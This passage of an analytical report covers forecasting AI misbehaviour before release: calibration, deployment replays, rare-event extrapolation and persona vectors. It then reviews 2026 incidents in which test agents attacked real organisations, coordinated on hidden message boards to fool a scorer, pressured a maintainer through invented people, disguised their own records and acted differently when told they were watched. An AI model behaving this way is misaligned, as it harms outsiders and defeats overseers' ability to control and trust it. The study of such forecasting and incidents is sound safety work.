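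The case of a model that is about to be replaced illustrates the difference between answering a questionnaire and acting as an agent. In the questionnaire, the model reads a short text stating that the company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent at the same company would see a stream of chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a list of files and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade. It would have to work out for itself that the upgrade meant its own replacement and that it could copy itself. It could choose among everything its tools allow instead of answering yes or no, and it would act over many steps, each of which changes what it sees next.

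These differences are reasons to doubt the inference, but they don't show how often it fails, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that this is an open empirical question. The inference could be wrong in either direction. An agent might never notice an opportunity that the questionnaire pointed out, or it might drift step by step into doing something it would have refused if asked.

A bare question may also look like a test. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule to set aside some value, such as sympathy. They also added a cue that the answers might be monitored, or a cue that they would not be. Averaged over 32 values, the difference in obedience to the rule between the two conditions ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending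 on the model. Most of these models are no longer new, and the wording of the rule varied from value to value. But if one sentence about monitoring can change a model's answers that much, the answers alone are weak evidence of what it would do unobserved.

Models sometimes describe themselves correctly. The model that Betley and his colleagues trained on insecure code gave its own alignment a low score, and the score was accurate. But the Llama model that Jose and Stastny had taught to approve of reward hacking was wrong about how learning to cheat would affect it. Reporting a tendency it already has may well be easier for a model than predicting what further training will do to it, although two cases can't establish that. Even the first model's correct answer was only a general rating, and nobody could have predicted from it that the model would praise Nazis when asked about dinner guests.

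A developer can check an agent's predictions about its own behaviour in any setting where she can run it. She could ask the agent how often it would use a password left in a file store, run the task a thousand times and compare the predicted rate with the observed one. If the two agreed across many different file stores, she would have some reason to believe its prediction for a similar one. In a setting she can't reproduce, she would have to assume that the agent's self-predictions are still accurate, and distribution shift could affect their accuracy just as it affects the agent's behaviour.

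## How well present methods forecast behaviour before release

A developer comparing predicted rates with observed ones needs a way to score forecasts, because a forecast can go wrong in more than one way. Suppose a company is about to replace one model with another, and three forecasters estimate how likely each of ten kinds of misconduct is to become more common. Five of the ten do. The first forecaster gives 80 per cent to five kinds, four of which become more common, and 20 per cent to the other five, one of which does. The second gives 100 per cent to the same first five and 0 per cent to the rest. The third gives 50 per cent to all ten.

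A forecaster is *calibrated* if events she gives an 80 per cent probability happen about 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for all other probabilities. The first and third forecasters are calibrated. The second is overconfident, because one of the five increases he called certain did not happen. The third forecaster lacks *discrimination*, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't, so the third set of forecasts can't help a company decide which problems to work on. The first two forecasters discriminate equally well.

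The *Brier score* measures both qualities. It is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The first forecaster was off by 0.2 eight times and by 0.8 twice, so her score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16. The second scores 0.20 and the third 0.25. On average, a forecaster gets the best score by stating the probability she believes, so she has no reason to exaggerate.

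### Agents that forecast their own success

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, applied these measures to agents' confidence in their own work. They treat predictability as one part of reliability, separate from how often an agent succeeds. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 airline customer service tasks. After each task, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded.

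Newer models were noticeably better calibrated, especially the Claude models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on the browsing tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent may therefore be right that it succeeds 70 per cent of the time, but unable to tell its user which 30 per cent of its work to check. Of the original 50 airline tasks, 24 contained errors, such as wrong answer keys. Leaving these out improved the agents' measured calibration, because a wrong key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

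Rabanser and colleagues also ran each task five times to measure consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of the runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four of the five runs scores only 0.36. All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, so it is easier to forecast what an agent will do overall than what it will do next. Over the two years, the models' accuracy rose much faster than their reliability.

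These confidence ratings come too late to help a user decide whether to start a task, but they can help her decide whether to check the result. They also address only whether the agent succeeds, and an agent can succeed by using a password without permission.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has developed a method of forecasting misconduct from records of what people asked its earlier models. It described an early version in December 2025, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the fullest account in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply. Another AI model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misconduct, and the rate of each kind is the forecast. After release, the same checker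 measures the rates in real conversations.

The team used the method on three releases, two of them in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, they replayed conversations that people had had with GPT-5.2. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
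| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all its replay forecasts, and says that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. Two of the behaviours became about three times as common. The replay forecast the increase in "lying about tools" (misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result) almost exactly. But it forecast that "calculator hacking" (using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search) would almost disappear, which was too low by a factor of 21.

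Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates across all three releases. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misconduct are about a hundred times as common as others whichever model is running. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the replay and about 0.87 for a forecast that simply repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

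The team's main test compared the same two forecasts using a different score. If a behaviour occurs *K* times in *N* replies, a forecast rate *p* scores

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)].

A forecast's score is higher the less probable it made the observed count, so lower scores are better. The replay scored better than the old rates on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Without fabricated facts, its average would have been better than that of the old rates.

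The replay was more useful where the rates changed a lot. For eight of the 11 behaviours whose real rate rose or fell at least 1.5-fold, its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. But a developer doesn't know before the release which behaviours these will be, and she can't rely on the replay to identify them, since it wrongly forecast a sixfold fall in calculator hacking.

Williams and colleagues took unusual care to make the test fair. They registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, then improved the method and registered new ones on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They also corrected a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. The error had made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were.

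To find out why the forecasts missed, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This should reproduce the observed rates, so any gap must come from differences between the replay and the real service, such as a tool returning a different result. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, caused by changes in what users asked. Engineers can make a replay more realistic, but they have less control over how people will use a new model.

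Outsiders can also try the method without access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in about 64 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

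### Why the usual safety scores forecast less well

System cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's abilities and risks, usually report how the model performs on difficult prompts. OpenAI uses real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. The results show how a model handles hard cases, but not how often such cases arise.

Williams and colleagues tried to turn these scores into forecasts. For each behaviour, they fitted the line

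log *q* = α log *x* + β,

where *x* is the failure rate on the difficult prompts and *q* is the rate in real use. They had only three earlier models from which to estimate the two constants, so a single odd result could change the line a great deal. For help with non-violent crime, the line forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the observed rate was 11.4.

They also asked the simpler question of whether each behaviour would become more or less common. The difficult prompts covered nine kinds of forbidden content. Over the three releases, the rates of these changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those cases and the difficult prompts in 7, about as many as guessing would. On extremism, every model had a failure rate of zero on the difficult prompts, so they couldn't show any change between models, although the real rate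 went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then to 0.8 and 4.6.

### Replaying an agent's work

A chat reply is fairly easy to replay, but an agent's work depends on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original run. The developer also can't let an untested model act on live systems, because it might do the damage she is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to imitate the agent's tools. They gave this second model a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of earlier tool results and read-only access to some services.

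To test how realistic the simulated runs were, the researchers showed a third model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitator had none of this extra information, and 49.5 per cent when the imitator had all of it. Guessing would give 50 per cent. But a simulated run can look real and still lead to the wrong forecast, for example if the imitator allows a log-in that the real server would refuse.

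OpenAI also used its replay of 54,218 staff coding tasks, in which Astra sometimes suspected a test, to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. An automatic monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to be chance. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read the company's messages. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did, but most other kinds of misconduct were rarer with Astra.

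The comparison supports a forecast that Astra will misbehave less than Sol in similar work. But it comes from two simulations, so it doesn't show how often Astra misbehaved in real use. OpenAI also warns that its staff's tasks differ from its customers'.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in a sample

OpenAI says its replays can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a model gives a catastrophic answer once in ten million messages, a replay of a million will probably miss it. At a billion messages a day, the model would give about a hundred such answers.

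Jones, Tong and colleagues developed a way to forecast such behaviour from a small sample in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Because a model's answers vary from run to run, each query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model misbehaves in response to it. A tester can estimate this by running the query many times, and can sometimes calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model. In the file store, the agent might use the password once in 10,000 runs with one error message and once in 50 with another. A thousand error messages that each produced good behaviour on the first try would still differ in how risky they were.

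The riskiest queries matter most, so Jones and colleagues study how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. They convert each probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises as *p* rises. The mathematics of extreme values, also used for events like floods, suggests that for high scores the share of queries above ψ often follows a simple rule:

ln(share above ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*,

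with *a* negative. They estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Setting the share to 1/*n* and converting the score back into a probability gives

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *c* · *n*^(1/*a*),

where *c* is a constant equal to e^(*b*/*a*). Because *a* is negative, the right-hand side shrinks as *n* grows, so *Q*(*n*) rises.

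Suppose that the riskiest query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, and the riskiest in a thousand has one of 0.001 (both figures are invented). The negative natural logarithm of the probability is 9.21 for the first and 6.91 for the second, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by 0.75. At 10,000 queries it is 5.18, a probability of about 0.006. The forecast probability is about 0.02 at 100,000 queries and about 0.05 at a million. A developer who had seen no misconduct in a thousand single runs could still expect the riskiest query in the first million to produce it in about one run in 20.

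In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested whether versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 would reveal how to make 19 dangerous substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sample sizes, 72 per cent of their forecasts for the riskiest query were this accurate, but the average error was about fiftyfold, so some must have been far off. These large errors mostly involved very small probabilities. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for theirs.

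The researchers also forecast how 100,000 standing instructions would affect a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But they acknowledge that a model's answers may not match what it does in more open situations.

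Many small risks can also add up to a large one. If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If each of 100,000 independent queries has a one in 50,000 chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is about 86 per cent.

The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the sample. Jones and colleagues tested it only on larger samples from that source, at most a thousand times the size of the original. Real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a more capable model. The forecast can allow for a very unlucky error message of a familiar kind, but not for a new kind that the customer's software introduces next year.

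### Looking for misconduct that nobody has listed

The replay can forecast how often a behaviour will occur only if someone has told the checker to look for it. Williams and colleagues therefore also had an automatic auditor read the simulated replies for new kinds of misconduct. They tested the auditor retrospectively on GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared, and report that it would have found the behaviour before release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only significant new kind of misconduct they knew of in these ChatGPT releases, so this is limited evidence that the auditor would find others.

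For GPT-5.4, the auditor found no new misconduct in about 700,000 real conversations. The team had calculated beforehand that a behaviour occurring in 0.00286 per cent of replies should appear about 20 times in a sample that size, with only a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They could therefore rule out new misconduct at or above that rate, provided the auditor notices anything that appears at least ten times, which they assumed but did not test.

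Automatic auditors often rely on reading the model's reasoning, which may become less informative. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the checker in their WildChat test, the average error for deception and similar misconduct rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the increase could be due to chance.

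An audit can also miss a strong tendency if nobody has built a situation that would bring it out. OpenAI wrote one of the tests in Astra's system card only after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The test gives a model very hard hacking exercises and places an off-limits server nearby, from which the model could steal the answer. At its highest reasoning setting and without the usual safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the server in 55.4 per cent of cases, while Astra never did. A few dozen runs would have revealed Sol's tendency if someone had thought of the test earlier.

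### Forecasts from inside the network

A developer may also be able to forecast how training data will change a model before training on it. Researchers working with Anthropic published a method for this in 2025, based on what they call *persona vectors*. They have a model answer the same questions twice, first with instructions to show a trait, such as malice, then with instructions to avoid it. They average the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, over each set of answers and subtract the second average from the first. The result, **v**, is a direction in which the activity moves when the model shows the trait.

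To assess a set of training examples, they measure how far the answers in it lie along this direction, and subtract the same measurement for the answers that the model would have given itself. If **h** is the internal activity for an answer in the data, and **h**₀ the activity for the model's own answer to the same prompt, the forecast depends on the average of

(**h** − **h**₀) · **v**.

A large positive value means the data should push the model towards the trait. In tests on two small open models, this value correlated strongly with how much more malicious, flattering or likely to make things up the models became after training.

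A developer can use a correlation to judge which of two datasets is likely to do more harm, but not to predict how often the trained model will misbehave. Predicting that would require a formula fitted to earlier training runs, like the one Mukherjee and colleagues used to forecast the spread of flattery. The developer also has to choose which traits to check for, and one who shared the expectations of the researchers Evans's team surveyed might never have checked a set of programming examples for malice. An average over the whole dataset could also hide a trait that the model shows only in particular situations, like the misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found when they asked for answers as Python text.

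### Why some capabilities are easier to forecast

Forecasts of a model's capability have one clear success. As developers use more computing power *C* for pretraining, the average penalty for predicting text, called the *loss*, falls along a smooth curve. Researchers call this a *scaling law*, and a common form is

*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *kC*^(−*s*),

where *L*₀ is the part that no amount of computing removes. If *s* is 0.05, for example, ten thousand times more computing power reduces the rest of the loss by 37 per cent. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately forecast the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

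A model's loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it doesn't show which tasks the model can do. In 2022 researchers described *emergent abilities*, such as adding long numbers, which small models seemed to lack and larger ones suddenly had. Others replied a year later that many of these jumps came from the way people scored the tasks. For example, if a model has an independent chance *p* of getting each digit of a ten-digit answer right, its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*^10. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 and then 0.95, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent and then 60 per cent.

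A sudden jump in ability can come from gradual improvement, and a forecaster who tracks that improvement can see the jump coming if she knows which smaller skills a task needs and how they combine. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on agents and concluded that success on smaller skills doesn't reliably add up to success on whole tasks. In one early test of trip planning, GPT-4 met all the requirements in only 0.6 per cent of cases, though it met individual requirements far more often. Later systems, with separate programs to check their plans, reached about 65 per cent. A forecast based on the model alone would have missed the effect of those programs.

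Trends in the length of tasks that agents can finish avoid some of this difficulty, because they measure whole tasks. Albayaydh and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model of early 2025 could finish tasks of about an hour half the time. Capability then grew faster than the trend suggested. Extending the trend by a year gives a little over three hours, which is below the whole interval that Cotra gives for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later.

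A model's propensities can also make its capabilities hard to measure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR considered none of its capability figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, because the model cheated on the tasks. A forecaster extending the capability trend then doesn't know where to put the latest point.

Misconduct may not follow a trend that can be extended to the next model. Williams and colleagues reported rates of hateful content per 100,000 replies of 11.4 for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1, 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. Pretraining reduces the same loss in every model, so a curve fitted to the loss of earlier models has a good chance of holding for the next. But the rate of hateful replies also depends on which examples developers add, what they reward and what users ask for, all of which can change with each release.

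## What evaluators expected and what agents did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute each found that agents had attacked real companies or people during a test. The design of a test shows what its operators expect. For example, operators who connect an agent to the internet and don't watch it work evidently expect it to do nothing online that they would need to stop. The incidents are therefore a rough check on forecasts, because these expectations have no stated probabilities to score.

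### An open connection at the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives agents hacking tasks in simulated networks to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In July it compared a new simulated network with an older one, using seven models and 122 runs. The testers gave the agents access to the live internet so they could download tools. They also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs.

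Most of these actions belonged to one long effort by an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5. It tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

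AISI admits that it did not anticipate behaviour this extensive and severe. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not seemed clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The testers in effect treated a low rate of misconduct in older models as if it ruled misconduct out, although the agents were able to contact strangers.

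AISI's explanation is that the agents were trying to complete the task and kept looking for a way to do it. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs an agent did the same thing even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were acting on real people, and describes the evidence as mixed.

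The counts differ sharply between models. One run accounts for both of the actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine runs must belong to Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 21 per cent of its runs. This is a poor estimate of its general rate because the runs were not independent: later agents built on what an earlier one had left. The other five models stayed within their limits in every run, but this is also limited evidence of how they generally behave. If each had about nine runs, a model that misbehaved 28 per cent of the time would still have had a 5 per cent chance of a clean record.

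### Isolated agents that found one another

OpenAI assumed that its agents could not reach the internet or one another, which was a stronger assumption than AISI's. On 7 July it restarted tests with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must use one particular weakness in a program to obtain a hidden piece of text. It launched tens of thousands of agents at about the same time. Most of the agents later involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

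Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack that breached parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

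Nobody could have predicted which agent would start the board, but it was much easier to foresee that some agent would start one. OpenAI wiped an earlier board on 6 July. The new agents had another by the afternoon of 8 July, and a few hours later an agent that didn't know about it started the one that became popular. Agents also seem to have independently invented personal mailboxes on the board at least twice. If one agent had not thought of a board or mailboxes, another probably would have.

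As Wijk and colleagues reconstruct it, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers to their exercises. Within hours of the board's first message, they had worked out a general way to produce the answers. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness.

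The agents were wrong about OpenAI's scorer. It did not read their records, so any agent could have submitted its answer and received full marks. A forecaster using Dennett's intentional stance would have needed to know about this mistake. If she knew only that the agents were seeking a high score and how OpenAI actually calculated it, she would have predicted that they would submit their answers and stop.

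Several agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task but give the others useful information. Some did so under pressure. One agent that had promised to take part tried to put it off, then wrote that fairness to the others was a reason to go ahead. A forecaster who assumed that each agent cared only about its own score would have been wrong here too. OpenAI believes that this kind of cooperation came from training in which agents worked together through an official tool.

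OpenAI describes the motive differently, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". That fits some of the earlier conduct, when agents lacked files they needed. For the July attack, Wijk and colleagues have better evidence, because they quote what the agents wrote as they planned it. But knowing the agents' goal and how capable they were would not have been enough to predict success. Most of the leading agents stopped abruptly on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs, so nobody knows whether they would have fooled the scorer. The agents' software environments also sometimes restarted without warning, and one agent tried the simpler task of predicting the next wave of restarts but was soon proved wrong.

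### The warning signs from May to July

OpenAI's history of the conduct starts two months before the attack. On 8 May, in a training run, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept working on it and tried to break into one of the few services it could reach. Four days later, another agent left a note asking whether anyone could supply a file it needed for its own task. Other agents found such notes and began to answer them.

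Around 26 May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded a service and brought it down. OpenAI investigated, fixed the weaknesses it found and restarted the tests three days later. It says the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet see the significance of the messages.

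After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its training records to measure how often such conduct had occurred. Cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had both increased over the runs that produced the research model. In some cases training had rewarded the probing. One agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the interface did not allow. It gained control of the underlying system, changed the time and received a positive reward. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data the agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

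The evidence for a rate prediction therefore existed before July, though nobody had collected it. It gave good reason to expect the trouble to start with exercises that no model had ever solved. ExploitGym had 198 of these among its 898 exercises, and they included 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. If that figure counts each exercise once, an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

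OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. These events were not independent. An impossible task gave a persistent agent a reason to search its surroundings, and the search led it to the messages. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three events a probability of one in ten. If they are independent, all three happen together one time in 1,000. But if the first raises the probability of each of the others to one in two, all three happen together one time in 40. The same combination had already occurred in May, so it is hard to accept that it was unexpected, except in the sense that the people who could have expected it did not have the facts.

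### What surprised an investigator

Cotra, one of the three investigators, has since described five things she got wrong at first. She assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had started several others. She thought that reports of agents "leaving notes" might refer to something minor, and that the agents were after the answers. She was also surprised by how far agents would go to help one another and how much effort they put into altering the records of their own work.

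When she made these guesses, she knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. But, as Vingean uncertainty would suggest, she could not predict from the result how they did it, how many took part or why. She has spent years forecasting AI, so most people would probably have done no better.

The investigators had extensive but incomplete access. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which OpenAI chose. Their agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. They could not run the research model, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained the model. About 7 per cent of the records they read contained actions that agents had deliberately disguised. All the disguises they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out better disguises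 that they had missed.

Wijk and colleagues had far too much material for three people to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the analysis. They say that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and warn that it may have made the agents look more honest, or better coordinated, than they were. The main events are well supported, because they appear in both the messages and the agents' own records, but the detailed account of the agents' motives is less certain.

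### The model that stopped

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In each case the model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests.

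The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, and in all four runs it continued the attack even though it recognised that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where 15 outside systems installed it. It reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, broke into one company's application, realised that the target was real and stopped.

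Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The last case led it to think that more advanced models might be responding better, though it warned that three cases could not establish this.

In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew much of this interpretation in a longer analysis. Its researchers had restarted the internal model from various points in the original run. In most reruns it continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck. The first report had treated the result of a single run as a trait of the model.

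Reruns also cast doubt on what Mythos 5 had written about being in a simulation. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence by itself, were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the task, so it evidently could judge the evidence correctly. Anthropic now says that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the company should not have inferred Claude's actual beliefs from its stated ones.

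Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. To predict its behaviour, a forecaster would therefore need to know what its instructions imply about permission. Mythos 5 was harder to influence, and even fairly strong signs that the target was real made little difference to what it did.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated that misconduct this serious was likely. Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it has now built one. In that exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, but Mythos 5 had repeatedly made the same claim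 while attacking real systems.

### Police tips and zoo entrances

These agents all had orders to hack something, but agents without such orders have also caused trouble. According to Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police*, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, used an online form to tell the police in Philadelphia that it might have seen someone matching a suspect's description. Anthropic also said that its agents had sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The company considers the practical effects minimal and has restricted some internet access during testing.

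The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports that a research group called Swarmchasers traced a stream of unusual requests to servers of the Chinese technology company Tencent. Between 28 September and 8 October, agents made 2,818 attempts to get information from Amap, a map service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba. They were looking up everyday details, such as which entrance visitors to a zoo mostly use. When Amap blocked their ordinary requests, they tried other routes, including using other people's access keys.

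Tencent said it was using the agents to evaluate other companies' models. It said it had not intended this behaviour and had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* (2026) points out that the task may have led to the behaviour, if the evaluation required data that only Amap displays. Most of the attempts failed, and Swarmchasers could not tell whether any agent completed its task.

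By late September, anyone who had read the summer's reports could have predicted that, in such a test, an agent with an open connection would often try routes its operator did not intend if it couldn't get what it needed by the permitted one. The Tencent case fits that forecast. But Alibaba could not have used the forecast to predict which routes the agents would try or how many attempts they would make.

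### Foreseen persistence or faulty security

People who were not surprised by the incidents can argue that everyone already knew agents would persist in pursuing a score, and that only the means were new. Researchers had studied reward hacking for years, and OpenAI points to its own work on the subject from a decade ago.

This is partly right, but "agents will persist" is a very vague forecast. An agent that tried ten permitted methods and then reported failure would also have matched it. The operators needed to know whether agents would go as far as attacking people outside the test, and how often. Their precautions suggest that they thought this unlikely or impossible. Many people find a general warning convincing afterwards because they know which of its possible meanings came true.

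Others blame ordinary configuration and security failures. A source told Axios (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026) that OpenAI and the firm running another of its tests had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different ideas of how the agents would use the internet. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed off as intended. OpenAI reports that its agents' tendency to attack outside systems in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software its customers use.

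These facts show that better engineering could have prevented most of the harm, but the models' behaviour still matters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, whereas in Anthropic's own tests the access was a mistake. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in both settings. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 9 of 43 runs and Sol in 1 of 35. The configuration can't explain that difference unless Mythos 5 happened to receive most of the faulty prompts.

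Clearer instructions might have helped in some of the tests, since neither AISI nor Anthropic told the agents which targets were off limits. But OpenAI did tell its agents that they had to use the specified weakness and would fail if they used any other. The agents discussed this rule at length and looked for ways around it. The rule also led them to think they had to fool a scorer.

For a forecaster, the security explanation is in one respect the more worrying of the two. OpenAI and Anthropic both thought their agents could not attack outsiders because the agents could not reach them. This is prediction by exclusion, the easiest kind to defend, and it failed in both cases. OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in the barriers, while in Anthropic's case the barrier was missing. Both companies had misjudged what their agents could do, as had the administrator who forgot about the settings file.

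### What incident counts leave out

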